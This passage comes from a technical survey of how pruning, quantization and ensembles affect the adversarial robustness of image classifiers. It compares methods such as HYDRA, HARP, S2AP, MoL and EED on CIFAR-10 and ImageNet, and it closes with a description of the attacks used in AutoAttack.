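| Weights | ‖W‖∞ | Largest shift in a neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 weights are 0.5 | 2 | 0.06 |
| One neuron has four weights of 1, the others have none | 4 | 0.12 |
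| Each neuron has a single weight of 1 | 1 | 0.03 |

The second and third layers both have 12 of their 16 weights at zero, but the second layer is four times as sensitive. This may help explain why unstructured pruning tends to do less harm than structured pruning.

Barsbey and colleagues derived an upper bound for each case. For singular values it is

‖W‖₂ ≤ (1 − r) / (1 − s) · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F

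Here h is the number of singular values and k is the number that dominate. The others make up a share r of the total, and the smallest dominant value is a fraction s below the largest. In the example, r and s are both zero. For (1, 1, 1, 1), k is 4 and the bound is 1, which is exact. For (2, 0, 0, 0), k is 1 and the bound is 4, twice the true value.

An upper bound can't prove that a layer is sensitive, since the true amplification may be much lower. Barsbey and colleagues therefore also derived lower bounds. For singular values, the lower bound is

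‖W‖₂ ≥ √((1 − h·r²) / k) · ‖W‖_F

In the example, it gives 1 and 2, and both are exact. So if the overall size stays fixed, strong concentration forces a single layer's amplification up.

The result for a whole network is only an upper bound. It multiplies the bounds for the separate layers, then corrects for how well the layers' sensitive directions line up. Two layers that each double a change can quadruple it if the change leaves the first layer along the second's sensitive direction, but the change disappears if it leaves along a direction that the second layer maps to zero.

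On small two-class MNIST networks, the resulting bound on the extra loss under attack was about ten times the measured value, but the two were closely correlated across networks (0.947). The bound is therefore better for comparing networks than for guaranteeing that one is safe.

### Making networks compressible

To test the theory, Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero. They removed no weights in most of these experiments, so the results show the effect of concentration itself. The table gives accuracies in percent for two pre-trained vision transformers, ViT and Swin, fine-tuned with increasing penalties. The attacks were ℓ∞ at a quarter of the usual radius.

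| Penalty strength | ViT on CIFAR-10, unaltered | ViT, attacked | Swin on SVHN, unaltered | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 38.3 | 88.9 | 38.4 |
| 0.005 | 92.1 | 36.9 | 88.7 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 89.3 | 21.9 | 88.0 | 32.6 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 | 12.3 | 88.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 | 11.1 | 87.5 | 8.3 |

The Swin network lost 30 points of robust accuracy but only 1.4 points on unaltered images, so testing it only on unaltered images would not have revealed the loss of robustness.

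Adversarial training made networks more robust overall, but compressibility still reduced their robustness by a similar proportion. Compressibility also reduced robustness on a new task, when Barsbey and colleagues trained a compressible network on CIFAR-100, froze it and added a new final layer for CIFAR-10.

Other experiments support the proposed mechanism. In a compressible network, PGD's perturbations aligned with the most sensitive direction within six steps, and those of an attack that uses only the network's output scores did so after about 200. Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on many different images. Scaling up all the weights made networks easier to attack one image at a time but not more vulnerable to universal perturbations.

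A very light penalty sometimes improved robustness slightly. The standard version of the penalty also shrinks the weights, which helps against attacks, and when the penalty is light this benefit can outweigh the harm from concentration. The same trade-off could explain some reports that moderate pruning makes networks more robust.

### Fine-tuning after pruning, and possible remedies

Barsbey and colleagues also pruned filters from two adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, one of them trained to be compressible. The ordinary network was more accurate and more robust before pruning. The compressible one held up considerably better under heavy pruning but never matched the ordinary network's unpruned performance.

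Robust accuracy fell much faster than ordinary accuracy as more filters were pruned, even after fine-tuning with attacked images. A pruned network that has recovered its ordinary accuracy through fine-tuning may therefore still have lost much of its robustness.

They tested three remedies based on the theory:

- Set the same limit in every layer on the share of total filter size that pruning may remove, instead of removing the same share of filters from each.
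- During training, penalize differences in size among the largest 5% of filters in each layer.
- Penalize alignment between the dominant directions of successive layers.

The first two remedies improved both ordinary and robust accuracy after pruning, and the third improved robustness in a separate experiment. Barsbey and colleagues doubt that any such remedy can completely remove the danger. They suggest combining moderate pruning with other methods, such as quantization or distillation (training a small network to imitate a larger one).

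### Learning which weights to remove

The usual way to prune is to remove the smallest weights, on the assumption that they matter least. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, argued that a small weight may still matter under attack. HYDRA therefore learns which weights to keep from the adversarial loss:

1. Train a full network adversarially.
2. Give each weight an importance score, initially proportional to the weight itself.
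3. Attack the training images, using only the weights with the highest scores (ignoring sign) to make predictions.
4. Adjust the scores to reduce the loss on the attacked images, leaving the weights unchanged, and repeat from step 3.
5. Remove the low-scoring weights for good and fine-tune the rest adversarially.

Keeping only the top-scoring weights is an all-or-nothing choice, so it has no useful gradient. HYDRA therefore updates the scores as if the gradient passed straight through that choice. Even a weight that is currently switched off gets an updated score, and can return if it would help.

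The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 under PGD attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The unpruned network scored 51.9%.

| Weights removed | Sparse network trained from scratch | Smallest weights removed | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45.6 | 47.7 | 49.5 |
| 95% | 42.3 | 45.2 | 48.7 |
| 99% | 24.6 | 34.1 | 41.7 |

HYDRA's advantage grew from about 2 points with 90% of the weights removed to almost 8 points with 99% removed. This advantage depended heavily on the initial scores. When those were random, accuracy with 90% of the weights removed was at most 45.2%, lower than from removing the smallest weights.

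### Pruning, factorizing and quantizing together

A year earlier, Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, had built three kinds of compression into adversarial training itself. Their method, ATMC, writes each layer's weights as

W = U·V + C

Factorization approximates W with the product U·V, which can describe a large matrix with fewer numbers, and C holds the corrections that the product misses. All three matrices must be sparse, with a set limit on the total number of nonzero entries across the network. Quantization limits each matrix to at most 2ᵇ different nonzero values, where b is the number of bits used to store each value.

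Gui and colleagues' ResNet-34 has about 21 million 32-bit weights. If the compressed version has a tenth as many nonzero numbers and stores each in 8 bits, the two savings multiply and the values take up a fortieth of the space, although the system also has to record their positions.

The sparsity and quantization limits are hard to enforce at once, so ATMC keeps two copies of the weights, one meeting each limit. Training reduces the adversarial loss while pulling the two copies together. ATMC also learns the allowed weight values by grouping similar weights, so the values need not be evenly spaced.

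Gui and colleagues reported a better balance of size, accuracy and robustness than when they applied compression and adversarial training one after the other.

### Re-testing the pruning methods

Many more pruning methods followed. Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 and found that only nine had originally been tested with AutoAttack, partly because some predate it. They then pruned networks using the available code and tested them all the same way. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, pruned by removing individual weights, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The last two rows are simple methods that ignore robustness when choosing which weights to remove.

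| Method | Unpruned | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.48 | 45.40 | 45.69 | 45.50 |
| FlyingBird | – | 46.49 | 46.10 | 42.02 |
| HYDRA | 46.92 | 43.34 | 42.45 | 38.80 |
| PwoA | 49.48 | 45.35 | 41.25 | 28.95 |
| Smallest weights, same share from every layer | – | 39.69 | 37.57 | 30.04 |
| Smallest weights, share set per layer (LAMP) | – | 42.19 | 39.94 | 36.98 |

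HARP and FlyingBird did best overall. Both learn how much to prune from each layer, which matters because layers differ greatly in size. The first layer of a typical CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has 1,728 weights in 64 filters. Removing 99% of those weights would leave 17, so most of the filters would be empty.

LAMP also varies the share by layer, but it uses a formula that is quick to compute instead of extra training. At 99% it beat five of the ten specialized methods, including PwoA. When Piras and colleagues tried to reproduce two of those five, *Masking Adversarial Damage* and RST, they got results well below the published ones, so the comparison may be unfair.

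For four methods with published PGD results, the new accuracies were 1.7 to 6.4 points lower than the published ones. The stronger attack probably explains much of this, although the networks and pruning levels did not match exactly. The ranking also depended on the perturbation radius. Among the top three methods, HARP was the most robust to small perturbations, FlyingBird to those around 8/255, and HYDRA to larger ones.

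Barsbey and colleagues offer a possible reason for HARP's success. They found that HARP keeps ‖W‖∞ lower than pruning every layer equally does, even though it isn't designed to. Grouped kernel pruning does the same without any adversarial training.

### Making the choice of weights more stable

When a method keeps only the highest-scoring weights, a tiny change in the scores can swap many weights in or out. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by shifting the scores slightly before each update, in the direction that raises the adversarial loss most. It then adjusts the scores to reduce the loss at that shifted point, so the final selection of weights should work even if the scores had come out a little differently.

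S2AP improved robust accuracy in 23 of 24 comparisons on CIFAR-10, by at most 1.3 points, and took about 15% longer. On SVHN it improved accuracy in 20 of 24 comparisons, but in two cases it lost about 4 or 5 points. The table gives AutoAttack accuracies, in percent, for S2AP combined with HARP.

| Network and dataset | Unpruned | 80% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
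| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 49.4 | 50.1 | 50.3 | 49.5 | 43.0 |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 50.1 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 51.0 | 44.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 36.8 | 34.6 | 25.6 | 22.1 | 15.8 |

On CIFAR-10, networks with 95% of their weights removed were as robust as the unpruned ones. The pruned networks also got another 100 passes of training, so this doesn't mean that pruning itself made them more robust. On ImageNet, removing 90% of the weights lowered robustness by 11 points. The network may have had less spare capacity on this harder task, but it also got only 25 passes of fine-tuning, with a faster form of adversarial training.

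Piras and colleagues also tried structured pruning, which here meant removing whole channels, groups of weights that ordinary hardware can skip. When this cut ResNet-18's computation to a fifteenth, HARP without S2AP scored 48.3% on CIFAR-10 and HYDRA scored 38.7%. Structured pruning can therefore preserve robustness quite well, at least on this dataset, if the method chooses how much to prune from each layer.

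### Tests with more than one norm

Most of this evidence covers only ℓ∞ attacks. The benchmark and S2AP both used a single norm, and HYDRA and ATMC were also designed around ℓ∞ attacks. Barsbey and colleagues tested ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and found that concentration in neurons and concentration in singular values each made networks less robust to both. They did not test ℓ1, and they reported the two norms separately, so union accuracy is unknown.

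The S2AP paper also reports tests on common corruptions such as noise and blur, which involve no attacker. ResNet-18 pruned with HARP and S2AP classified about 73% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly at every pruning level from 80% to 95%, and 68.5% at 99%. As in the ℓ∞ results, accuracy changed little until the 99% level.

Pruning may need more care when a network has to resist several perturbation types, because HYDRA's scores depend on the attack used to learn them. A weight that matters only against ℓ1 attacks could get a low score and be pruned if the scores were learned with a different attack. Learning the scores with MAX or MSD attacks would be a natural remedy.

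### What rounding does to an attack

Quantization alters the weights slightly. If the system also rounds the values it computes with, the rounding can erase or enlarge an attacker's small change.

Suppose a system rounds pixel values to 16 levels spaced 17 brightness steps apart. Every value from 26 to 42 becomes 34. An attacker who raises a value from 34 to 42 achieves nothing, but one who raises it from 42 to 43 changes the rounded value from 34 to 51, so a change of one step becomes a change of 17.

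If the attacker raises all values by 8 steps, 8 of the 17 values in each interval cross the threshold and jump by 17, while the other 9 stay where they are. The average change is 8 steps, the same as without rounding. Rounding may even help an ℓ1 attacker, who can cause a larger total change with the same budget by altering only values just below or above a threshold. The same arithmetic applies to values that a low-precision network rounds between its layers.

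Rounding can also make a quantized network look robust through gradient masking, because its gradient is zero between thresholds. An attacker can avoid this by treating rounding as if it passed the gradient through unchanged, as HYDRA does when it learns its scores, or by computing the attack on a full-precision copy. One reason for caution is that a stronger attack removed almost all of the robustness reported for EMPIR, the ensemble with low-precision members.

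### Stacking several reductions

Small devices often need more than one kind of compression. *The Effects of Compounded Model Size Reductions on Adversarial Robustness* (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2025) tested quantization, pruning and clustering (making groups of weights share one value), alone and combined. The networks had been adversarially trained, and the attacks were PGD and a single-step attack.

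Each reduction generally made the networks less robust, but combining them did no more harm than using one alone. This fits Gui and colleagues' results with ATMC and supports Barsbey and colleagues' suggestion to combine moderate amounts of several methods. Some reductions seemed to increase resistance to small perturbations, but both attacks rely on gradients, so gradient masking could explain part of that gain where quantization was involved.

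## Do ensembles and compression work together?

Pruning lets a defender store several specialist networks in the space of one or two full networks, and the resulting ensemble can keep most of its robustness. It is less clear whether such an ensemble beats a single well-trained network of the same total size, because the published comparisons mostly use baselines that are smaller, badly trained or tested differently.

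### Seven pruned specialists and a gate

Cheng and colleagues designed More or Less (MoL) to run specialists on small devices such as phones. MoL has seven specialists: one trained on unaltered images, three trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and one each for fog, snow and rotation. Training them in parallel lets a defender add one without retraining the others. A gate then learns to combine their outputs, while adversarial training of the whole system fine-tunes the specialists. MoL closely follows MoRE, an earlier system from much the same team, but also prunes the specialists.

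Seven specialists at a quarter of their original size have as many weights as 1.75 full networks (7 × 1/4), and at an eighth they have as many as 0.875. The gate adds to these totals. MoRE's gate is a full ResNet-18, and if MoL's gate is the same size and unpruned, the totals are 2.75 and 1.875 networks. In the second case, the gate is larger than all seven specialists combined.

Storing a pruned network also requires a record of which weights remain. The simplest record uses one bit per original weight. With 32-bit weights, this adds 7/32, or about 0.22, of the size of one unpruned network across the seven specialists. If pruning removes weights in blocks of four, one bit per block is enough, and the extra storage falls to about 0.05.

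### Single weights, filters or blocks

Cheng and colleagues pruned single weights, whole filters or blocks. Block pruning is coarser than pruning single weights and finer than pruning filters. It arranges a layer's weights as a matrix, divides the matrix into small blocks (four weights by one, for instance) and keeps or removes each block as a unit. Processors that handle many numbers at once can skip a missing block much more easily than scattered single weights.

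The table gives each CIFAR-10 specialist's accuracy, in percent, on the kind of image it was trained for.

| Specialist | Quarter size: single weights | Filters | Blocks | Eighth size: single weights | Filters | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.5 | 93.9 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 91.8 | 95.5 |
| ℓ1 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 49.7 | 54.0 |
| ℓ2 | 51.1 | 47.9 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 44.5 | 49.3 |
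| ℓ∞ | 49.9 | 45.9 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 41.2 | 49.0 |
| Fog | 89.1 | 74.7 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 68.7 | 89.6 |
| Snow | 72.1 | 63.5 | 69.6 | 65.5 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Rotation | 82.0 | 70.8 | 79.7 | 78.3 | 69.8 | 80.6 |

Block pruning stays within 2.5 points of single-weight pruning in every row. Filter pruning does worse everywhere, and the fog specialist loses the most, about 14 points at a quarter of its size and 21 at an eighth.

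The results are less even on Tiny-ImageNet. Block pruning to a quarter of the size left the three norm specialists about as robust as before. The ℓ∞ specialist, for example, went from 21.9% to 21.5%. But the fog specialist fell from 56.5% to 37.0%, and the snow specialist from 18.5% to 6.3%. A compression level that suits one specialist can therefore greatly weaken another, and a defender with a fixed budget might do better to prune the specialists by different amounts.

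Heavy pruning may also make a specialist less useful outside its own perturbation type. When block pruning cut the ℓ∞ specialist from a quarter to an eighth of its original size, its accuracy fell by only a point against ℓ∞ attacks, but from 49.9% to 30.0% against ℓ1 attacks. The other two kinds of pruning show the same drop. If the drop is real, wrongly sending an ℓ1 attack to the ℓ∞ specialist reduces the ensemble's accuracy more after compression. But accuracy against ℓ2 attacks hardly changed, so the drop could also come from a difference in how the ℓ1 attack was run.

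### How the whole system did

On CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues compared MoL at three sizes with MAX, AVG and MSD, the three methods for training one network against several norms. The radii were 16 for ℓ1, 1.0 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. They ran twelve attacks, and the table gives accuracies in percent for some of them, including DDN, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that causes an error. The "All attack" row gives their own summary figure, and the last row gives the lowest accuracy under any of the twelve attacks.

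| Test | MAX | AVG | MSD | MoL, full size | MoL, quarter | MoL, eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 74.30 | 72.04 | 71.18 | 87.11 | 84.94 | 84.23 |
| PGD ℓ1 | 47.69 | 49.08 | 51.40 | 55.71 | 54.04 | 53.37 |
| PGD ℓ2 | 46.54 | 45.35 | 43.75 | 54.21 | 52.45 | 49.52 |
| PGD ℓ∞ | 40.27 | 38.40 | 42.66 | 52.01 | 46.44 | 45.87 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.01 | 32.20 | 34.65 | 33.80 | 35.26 | 36.08 |
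| DDN | 28.30 | 31.40 | 24.90 | 41.80 | 45.50 | 47.00 |
| "All attack" | 33.00 | 32.20 | 36.40 | 44.20 | 40.00 | 39.00 |
| Lowest of the twelve | 28.30 | 29.82 | 24.90 | 33.80 | 35.26 | 36.08 |

Under PGD, MoL beats the single networks at every size, and it is at least 9.9 points more accurate on unaltered images. Compression reduced accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD by 5.6 points at a quarter of the size and 6.1 at an eighth, although Cheng and colleagues say the reduction in size came "without compromising robustness".

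The "All attack" figures are hard to interpret. They cannot be union accuracies over the twelve attacks on the same images, because in every column they are higher than the lowest single-attack figure. For example, full-size MoL has 44.20% accuracy under "all" attacks but 33.80% under Gaussian noise alone.

The tests seem to have used different numbers of images, judging by how the results are rounded. All eleven "All attack" figures that Cheng and colleagues report, including those from a second experiment with weather and rotation, are multiples of 0.2, as they would be with 500 images. The DDN figures are multiples of 0.1, which fits 1,000 images. PGD figures such as 52.01% require far more images, probably the whole test set of 10,000.

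Different images alone can't explain the discrepancy, however. With 500 images, the sampling error for an accuracy near 44% is about two points, and the gap is over ten. The "All attack" figure must leave out the noise attack, and probably DDN as well. It might cover only the three PGD attacks, since in this experiment it is always a few points below the lowest of those. But that doesn't fit the second experiment, where AVG's "All attack" figure is 30.80%, higher than its 24.08% under ℓ∞ PGD.

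The last row of the table is a safer guide because it should be an upper limit on true union accuracy, apart from sampling error. MoL still leads by 4 to 11 points in that row, but the actual union accuracies could be closer together. The limits also rise slightly as MoL gets smaller, which is the opposite of the order in the "All attack" row.

Random noise did far more damage than ℓ1 PGD to all six systems. It should do much less within the same radius because it isn't optimized to cause errors, so either the PGD attack was weak or the noise exceeded the ℓ1 radius. Also, none of the twelve attacks specifically targeted the gate.

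### What the gate loses

The second experiment added fog, snow and rotation. At a quarter of its size, MoL classified 30.3% of foggy images correctly, 36.9% of snowy ones and 48.8% of rotated ones. A quarter-size network with no defence got 18.1% on fog. The block-pruned specialists for these conditions reached 88.9%, 69.6% and 79.7% on their own. Unless the whole system was tested on much harsher weather, the gate loses most of the fog specialist's accuracy.

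MAX and AVG did even worse on fog, at 25.7% and 24.5%. The compressed system sometimes beat the full-size one in this experiment, for example on rotation, where full-size MoL scored 43.8%. Pruning might reduce overfitting to the training attacks, but the compressed system's better scores could also be partly due to the small and varying numbers of test images.

### Were the baselines good enough?

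MAX, AVG and MSD each produce one network, and Cheng and colleagues' table doesn't include larger versions that match MoL's size. Full-size MoL therefore had several times as many weights as the networks it was compared with. The compressed versions of MoL are closer to those networks in number of weights, depending on the size of the gate.

The baselines also look undertrained. The MSD network in the ERMC experiments classified 81.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 71.2% here. It used the same ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii and a somewhat smaller ℓ1 radius. That network may have been larger, but the Tiny-ImageNet results also suggest undertraining.

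| Tiny-ImageNet test | MAX | AVG | MSD | MoL, full size | MoL, quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 21.86 | 23.58 | 28.70 | 50.87 | 46.23 |
| ℓ1 attacks | 14.38 | 17.66 | 14.56 | 25.81 | 22.07 |
| ℓ2 attacks | 16.20 | 17.54 | 19.26 | 27.96 | 24.55 |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 16.62 | 15.36 | 14.79 | 23.65 | 19.98 |

Cheng and colleagues' own ℓ∞ specialist, a single network that never trained on the other norms, classified 42.8% of unaltered images correctly. Under PGD, its accuracy was 31.6%, 22.1% and 21.9% against the three norms, higher than MAX, AVG and MSD on all three and higher than quarter-size MoL on two. The tests of the full systems may have combined several attacks per norm, which would make them harder, so the robust accuracies aren't strictly comparable. The accuracies on unaltered images are comparable, and a competent multi-norm network should not be 14 to 21 points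 below an ℓ∞ specialist. When fog, snow and rotation were added, MAX classified only 8.2% of unaltered images correctly, which is so low that it is better treated as a failed training run than as a baseline.

MoL's lead on Tiny-ImageNet is therefore weak evidence about ensembles in general. It does suggest that separate specialists are easier to train than one network that handles six perturbation types, which is of some practical use.

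### Speed on a phone

Cheng and colleagues timed the pruned networks on the graphics processor of a Samsung Galaxy S10. A specialist pruned to a quarter of its original size needed 2.4 times less computation and ran 2.2 times faster. One pruned to an eighth needed 4.5 times less computation and ran 3.8 times faster. Computation falls less than size because layers differ in how often they reuse each weight.

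The whole system's reported latency fell by a factor of 1.8 at a quarter of the size and 3.1 at an eighth, a reduction attributed to the specialists' ability to run in parallel. Running them in parallel reduces latency but not the total computation. Seven specialists at a quarter of their size still need 7/2.4, or about 2.9, times the computation of one full network, and at an eighth they need about 1.6 times, before counting the gate. On a phone, the extra computation drains the battery faster, and there may not be enough idle processors to run everything at once.

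### Several prunings of one network

Jung and Song (2025), in *Two is Better than One*, started from a single adversarially trained network and pruned it in several different ways. Their method, Efficient Ensemble Defense (EED), uses four importance scores to decide which weights to keep:

- the weight's size relative to the largest weight in its layer
- how strongly the weight's neuron influences the output, traced back through the absolute weights of all later layers
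- half the second derivative of the loss with respect to the weight, times the weight squared, which estimates how much the loss would rise without it
- the weight multiplied by the scaling factor that batch normalization applies to its channel

The scores rank the weights differently, so each pruned copy keeps some weights that the others have lost. To increase the differences, Jung and Song also vary the data used for pruning. They split the training images into four parts and use one part for every copy. They prune three copies per score, and each of the three also gets a different one of the remaining parts. The resulting 12 sub-models can form 4,083 different ensembles of two or more.

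EED picks a small ensemble with a high diversity score:

D = 1 − p₂ / p₁

Here p₁ is the probability that a randomly chosen member fails on an attacked image, and p₂ is the probability that two randomly chosen members both fail on it. Suppose an ensemble has three members. On 60% of images none fails, on 30% exactly one fails, and on 10% all three fail. Then p₁ is 0.3/3 + 0.1 = 0.2, p₂ is 0.1, and D is 0.5. If members always failed together, D would be 0.

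Jung and Song set a demanding threshold of 0.7 for D. If three or four members each fail on half of the images, D can reach only 0.67, even when their failures overlap as little as possible. Strong attacks fool networks like these on roughly half of the images, so the attack behind the diversity scores was probably milder, perhaps one that transfers from a single member to the rest. As with DVERGE, a good score on such a test would be little evidence that the ensemble can withstand an attack on all its members together.

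The chosen members then train together. The loss rewards differences between their outputs, penalizes high scores for wrong classes, and pushes weights and activations towards zero to keep the ensemble small. To keep 20% of the original weights in total, EED prunes each of the four members to about 5%.

### How EED compares with one pruned network

The table gives accuracy in percent under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. HYDRA, HARP and FlyingBird each produce one pruned network. The unpruned network scored 48.02%.

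| Weights removed in total | HYDRA | HARP | FlyingBird | EED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.12 | 46.93 | 45.13 | 52.35 |
| 80% | 43.74 | 45.36 | 44.41 | 48.13 |
| 90% | 43.34 | 45.40 | 46.49 | 46.85 |
| 95% | 42.45 | 45.40 | 46.10 | 45.69 |

Unlike MoL's comparison, this one is between models of equal size. EED has a clear lead when up to 80% of the weights are removed, but the lead nearly disappears at 90%, and FlyingBird is ahead at 95%. Jung and Song attribute this to the loss of diversity when each ensemble member gets very small. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and 90% of the weights removed, EED scored 26.9% and the best single pruned network 24.8%, compared with 28.8% before pruning.

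The size of the lead is uncertain because some figures seem to be copying errors. Under each of the four attacks, HARP's result is the same at 95% as at 90%. In the pruning benchmark described earlier, HARP scores 45.69% at the 95% level, the same as EED's figure. On SVHN, EED's results at 50% and 80% are identical for every attack.

More recently, a single carefully pruned network has also done at least as well as the EED ensemble at the same size. HARP with S2AP, which makes the choice of weights to remove more stable, scored 50.1% with 80% of the weights removed and 50.3% with 90% removed, on the same architecture, dataset and attack. These scores are 2.0 and 3.5 points higher than EED's, and the slightly more robust network it started from (49.4%) explains only part of that difference.

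EED's extra training probably matters more than the number of members. The unpruned network was trained for 100 passes, and EED added 20 for pruning, 40 for fine-tuning the sub-models and 80 for training them together. When Jung and Song removed EED's penalties at the 80% level, robust accuracy fell from 48.1% to 36.4% without the penalty on wrong classes, 31.6% without the penalty on size, and 28.9% without both. All three results are far below that of HARP's single network, so combining different prunings was not enough by itself to match it.

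### Adding members only when needed

EED doesn't always run the whole ensemble. It starts with one member, adds the others one at a time and averages their predictions. After each addition it computes a probability of stopping:

q = σ(a · U + b · C)

U measures how much the latest member changed the average prediction, C is the square of the highest class probability, a and b are constants, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If b is positive, a confident prediction tends to end the process early.

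With 80% of the weights removed, the stopping rule hardly affected speed. EED ran 1.86 times as fast as the unpruned network with the rule and 1.80 times as fast without it. With 50% removed, the ensemble is larger, and EED ran 1.64 times as fast as the unpruned network with the rule and 1.27 times as fast without it.

At 50%, the rule also raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.8% to 52.4%. Jung and Song suggest that larger ensembles contain members that conflict. Gradient masking could also explain the gain, if the attack's gradients don't pass properly through the decision to stop. A better test would attack the rule directly by making the first member wrong and very confident. This might end the process there, so the attacker would have to fool only one heavily pruned network.

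EED was not designed for several perturbation types, and its tests barely cover them. Almost all used ℓ∞ attacks with a radius of 8/255; the exception is an ℓ2 version of DeepFool. Jung and Song report the same radius for that attack and say it cut the unpruned network's accuracy from 87% to 53%. An ℓ2 radius of 8/255 is a sixteenth of the usual size and could hardly have caused such a large drop, so the true radius is unclear. Jung and Song ran no ℓ1, rotation or weather tests.

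### Compressed ensembles for weather and noise

The best evidence that ensembles and compression can work together comes from tests on corrupted images rather than adversarial ones. In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) tested pruned networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 common corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG artefacts.

Earlier studies had found that pruning made networks perform much worse on corrupted images, but Diffenderfer and colleagues showed that this depends on the pruning method. They compared six methods on five architectures, removing 50% to 95% of the weights. The two traditional methods, which prune either once after training or gradually during it, reduced accuracy on corrupted images, especially at high pruning levels. The other four matched or improved on the unpruned network. These four come from research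 on "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that can perform as well as the full network.

One of the four methods, learning rate rewinding, trains the network, then repeatedly prunes it a little, restarts the schedule of training step sizes and trains it again. Another keeps the weights at their random starting values and learns only which to remove. A third does the same but also reduces every remaining weight to one of two values. Diffenderfer and colleagues could not explain why these methods helped and the traditional ones didn't.

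They then combined two, four or six pruned networks. They trained half of them on images with added Gaussian noise and the other half on images altered with AugMix, which blends several random alterations of each picture. The gate, which has no trained weights, measures how strong the coarse and fine patterns are in the incoming images. It compares this spectrum with stored spectra from 5,000 training images of each kind and runs only the networks whose training images are more similar. This halves the computation. For pairs of networks, using the gate was also one to two points more accurate on corrupted images than averaging the outputs of both.

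| System | Memory (MB) | Unaltered images (%) | Corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method, one ResNet-50 | 94.1 | 94.9 | 92.2 |
| Six pruned WideResNet-18 networks | 53.6 | 96.8 | 92.8 |

The six networks take about 9 MB each. A single WideResNet-18 with 96% of its weights removed, trained with AugMix, reached 91.2% on corrupted images. Adding the other five networks and the gate therefore raised accuracy by about 1.5 points and used at least six times the memory. The single network also beat an unpruned ResNeXt-29 trained with AugMix by more than two points, so starting with a larger network and pruning it heavily may use memory better than training a smaller one. On CIFAR-100-C, the best ensemble scored 71.3%, compared with 65.1% for the previous best method.

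The smallest ensembles, made of networks whose weights take only two values, used as little as 1.67 MB and performed about as well as an unpruned network. The memory figures are calculated from the number of remaining weights, and Diffenderfer and colleagues note that achieving the savings would require specialized hardware.

They also proved that the robustness a network loses when it moves from its training images to corrupted ones is at most the distance between the two image distributions. A gate can shrink that distance by picking the network whose training images are most similar to the corrupted ones, whereas adding more training images of the same kind does not. The benefit depends on having varied specialists and on the corruption resembling at least one specialist's training images.

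None of these results apply directly to deliberate attacks. The gate analyzed images in batches of 100, and every image in a batch had the same corruption. An attacker could alter each image differently, or add a faint pattern that shifts the spectrum and makes the gate run the wrong networks.

### What a fair comparison would need

Yang (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Robust Deep Neural Network Models*, combined DVERGE with compression and found that robustness increased with the number of ensemble members. But each member adds weights and computation, and a single network usually becomes more robust as it gets larger too. Attributing the gain to the ensemble therefore requires comparing it with a single network that has the same number of weights and uses the same amount of computation.

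A single network can't always match an ensemble in both storage and computation. With a full ResNet-18 as its gate, quarter-size MoL would store 2.75 networks' worth of weights and use about 3.9 networks' worth of computation. The number of weights in a convolutional layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so a single ResNet-18 would need layers about 1.66 times as wide to match the storage and almost twice as wide to match the computation. A careful study would test both, along with a still larger network pruned to the same budget, since pruned larger networks did well in Diffenderfer and colleagues' tests and in S2AP's.

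The methods also have to be trained on equal terms. For the same number of passes over the training data, seven specialists take about as much computation as one network of the same architecture trained with MAX on six perturbation types, because MAX runs six attacks on every image. A wider network needs more computation per pass, and joint fine-tuning adds computation for the ensemble, so the study should fix the total without restricting how each method uses it. Each method also needs its own tuning. The single network should use a recent method such as E-AT or RAMP, and a network that does worse on every norm than an ℓ∞ specialist is too weak a baseline.

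The tests should measure every system's union accuracy on the same images. With 10,000 images, the sampling error is about half a percentage point, which is small enough to detect the differences between the systems. With 500, it is over two points. The attacks must also target every part of the ensemble, including its gate and any stopping rule. Low-precision members need especially careful testing because EMPIR's reported robustness almost vanished under a stronger attack.

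A final test should compare the ensemble with a version that averages the outputs instead of using a gate. If that version does equally well, the gate only adds overhead. On fog, MoL scored 30% while the specialist inside it scored 89%, which suggests that a better gate could improve results far more than further work on pruning.

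## How should robustness across attack families be measured?

Researchers have a well-established test for robustness to one norm at one radius. Testing against several perturbation types is less settled, and the benchmarks for it omit some of the attacks that matter most for gated or quantized systems.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Many of the results described so far come from AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* after finding two reasons why ordinary PGD can miss adversarial inputs.

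One weakness of PGD is its fixed step size. The loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so running PGD for longer may not make it much stronger. Auto-PGD (APGD) instead starts with steps of twice the perturbation radius, to search widely, and reduces them later to search more closely. At set points, it checks whether at least three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss. If they didn't, or if the best loss so far has stalled, APGD halves the step size and restarts from the best point it has found. In a 100-step attack, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, then more often.

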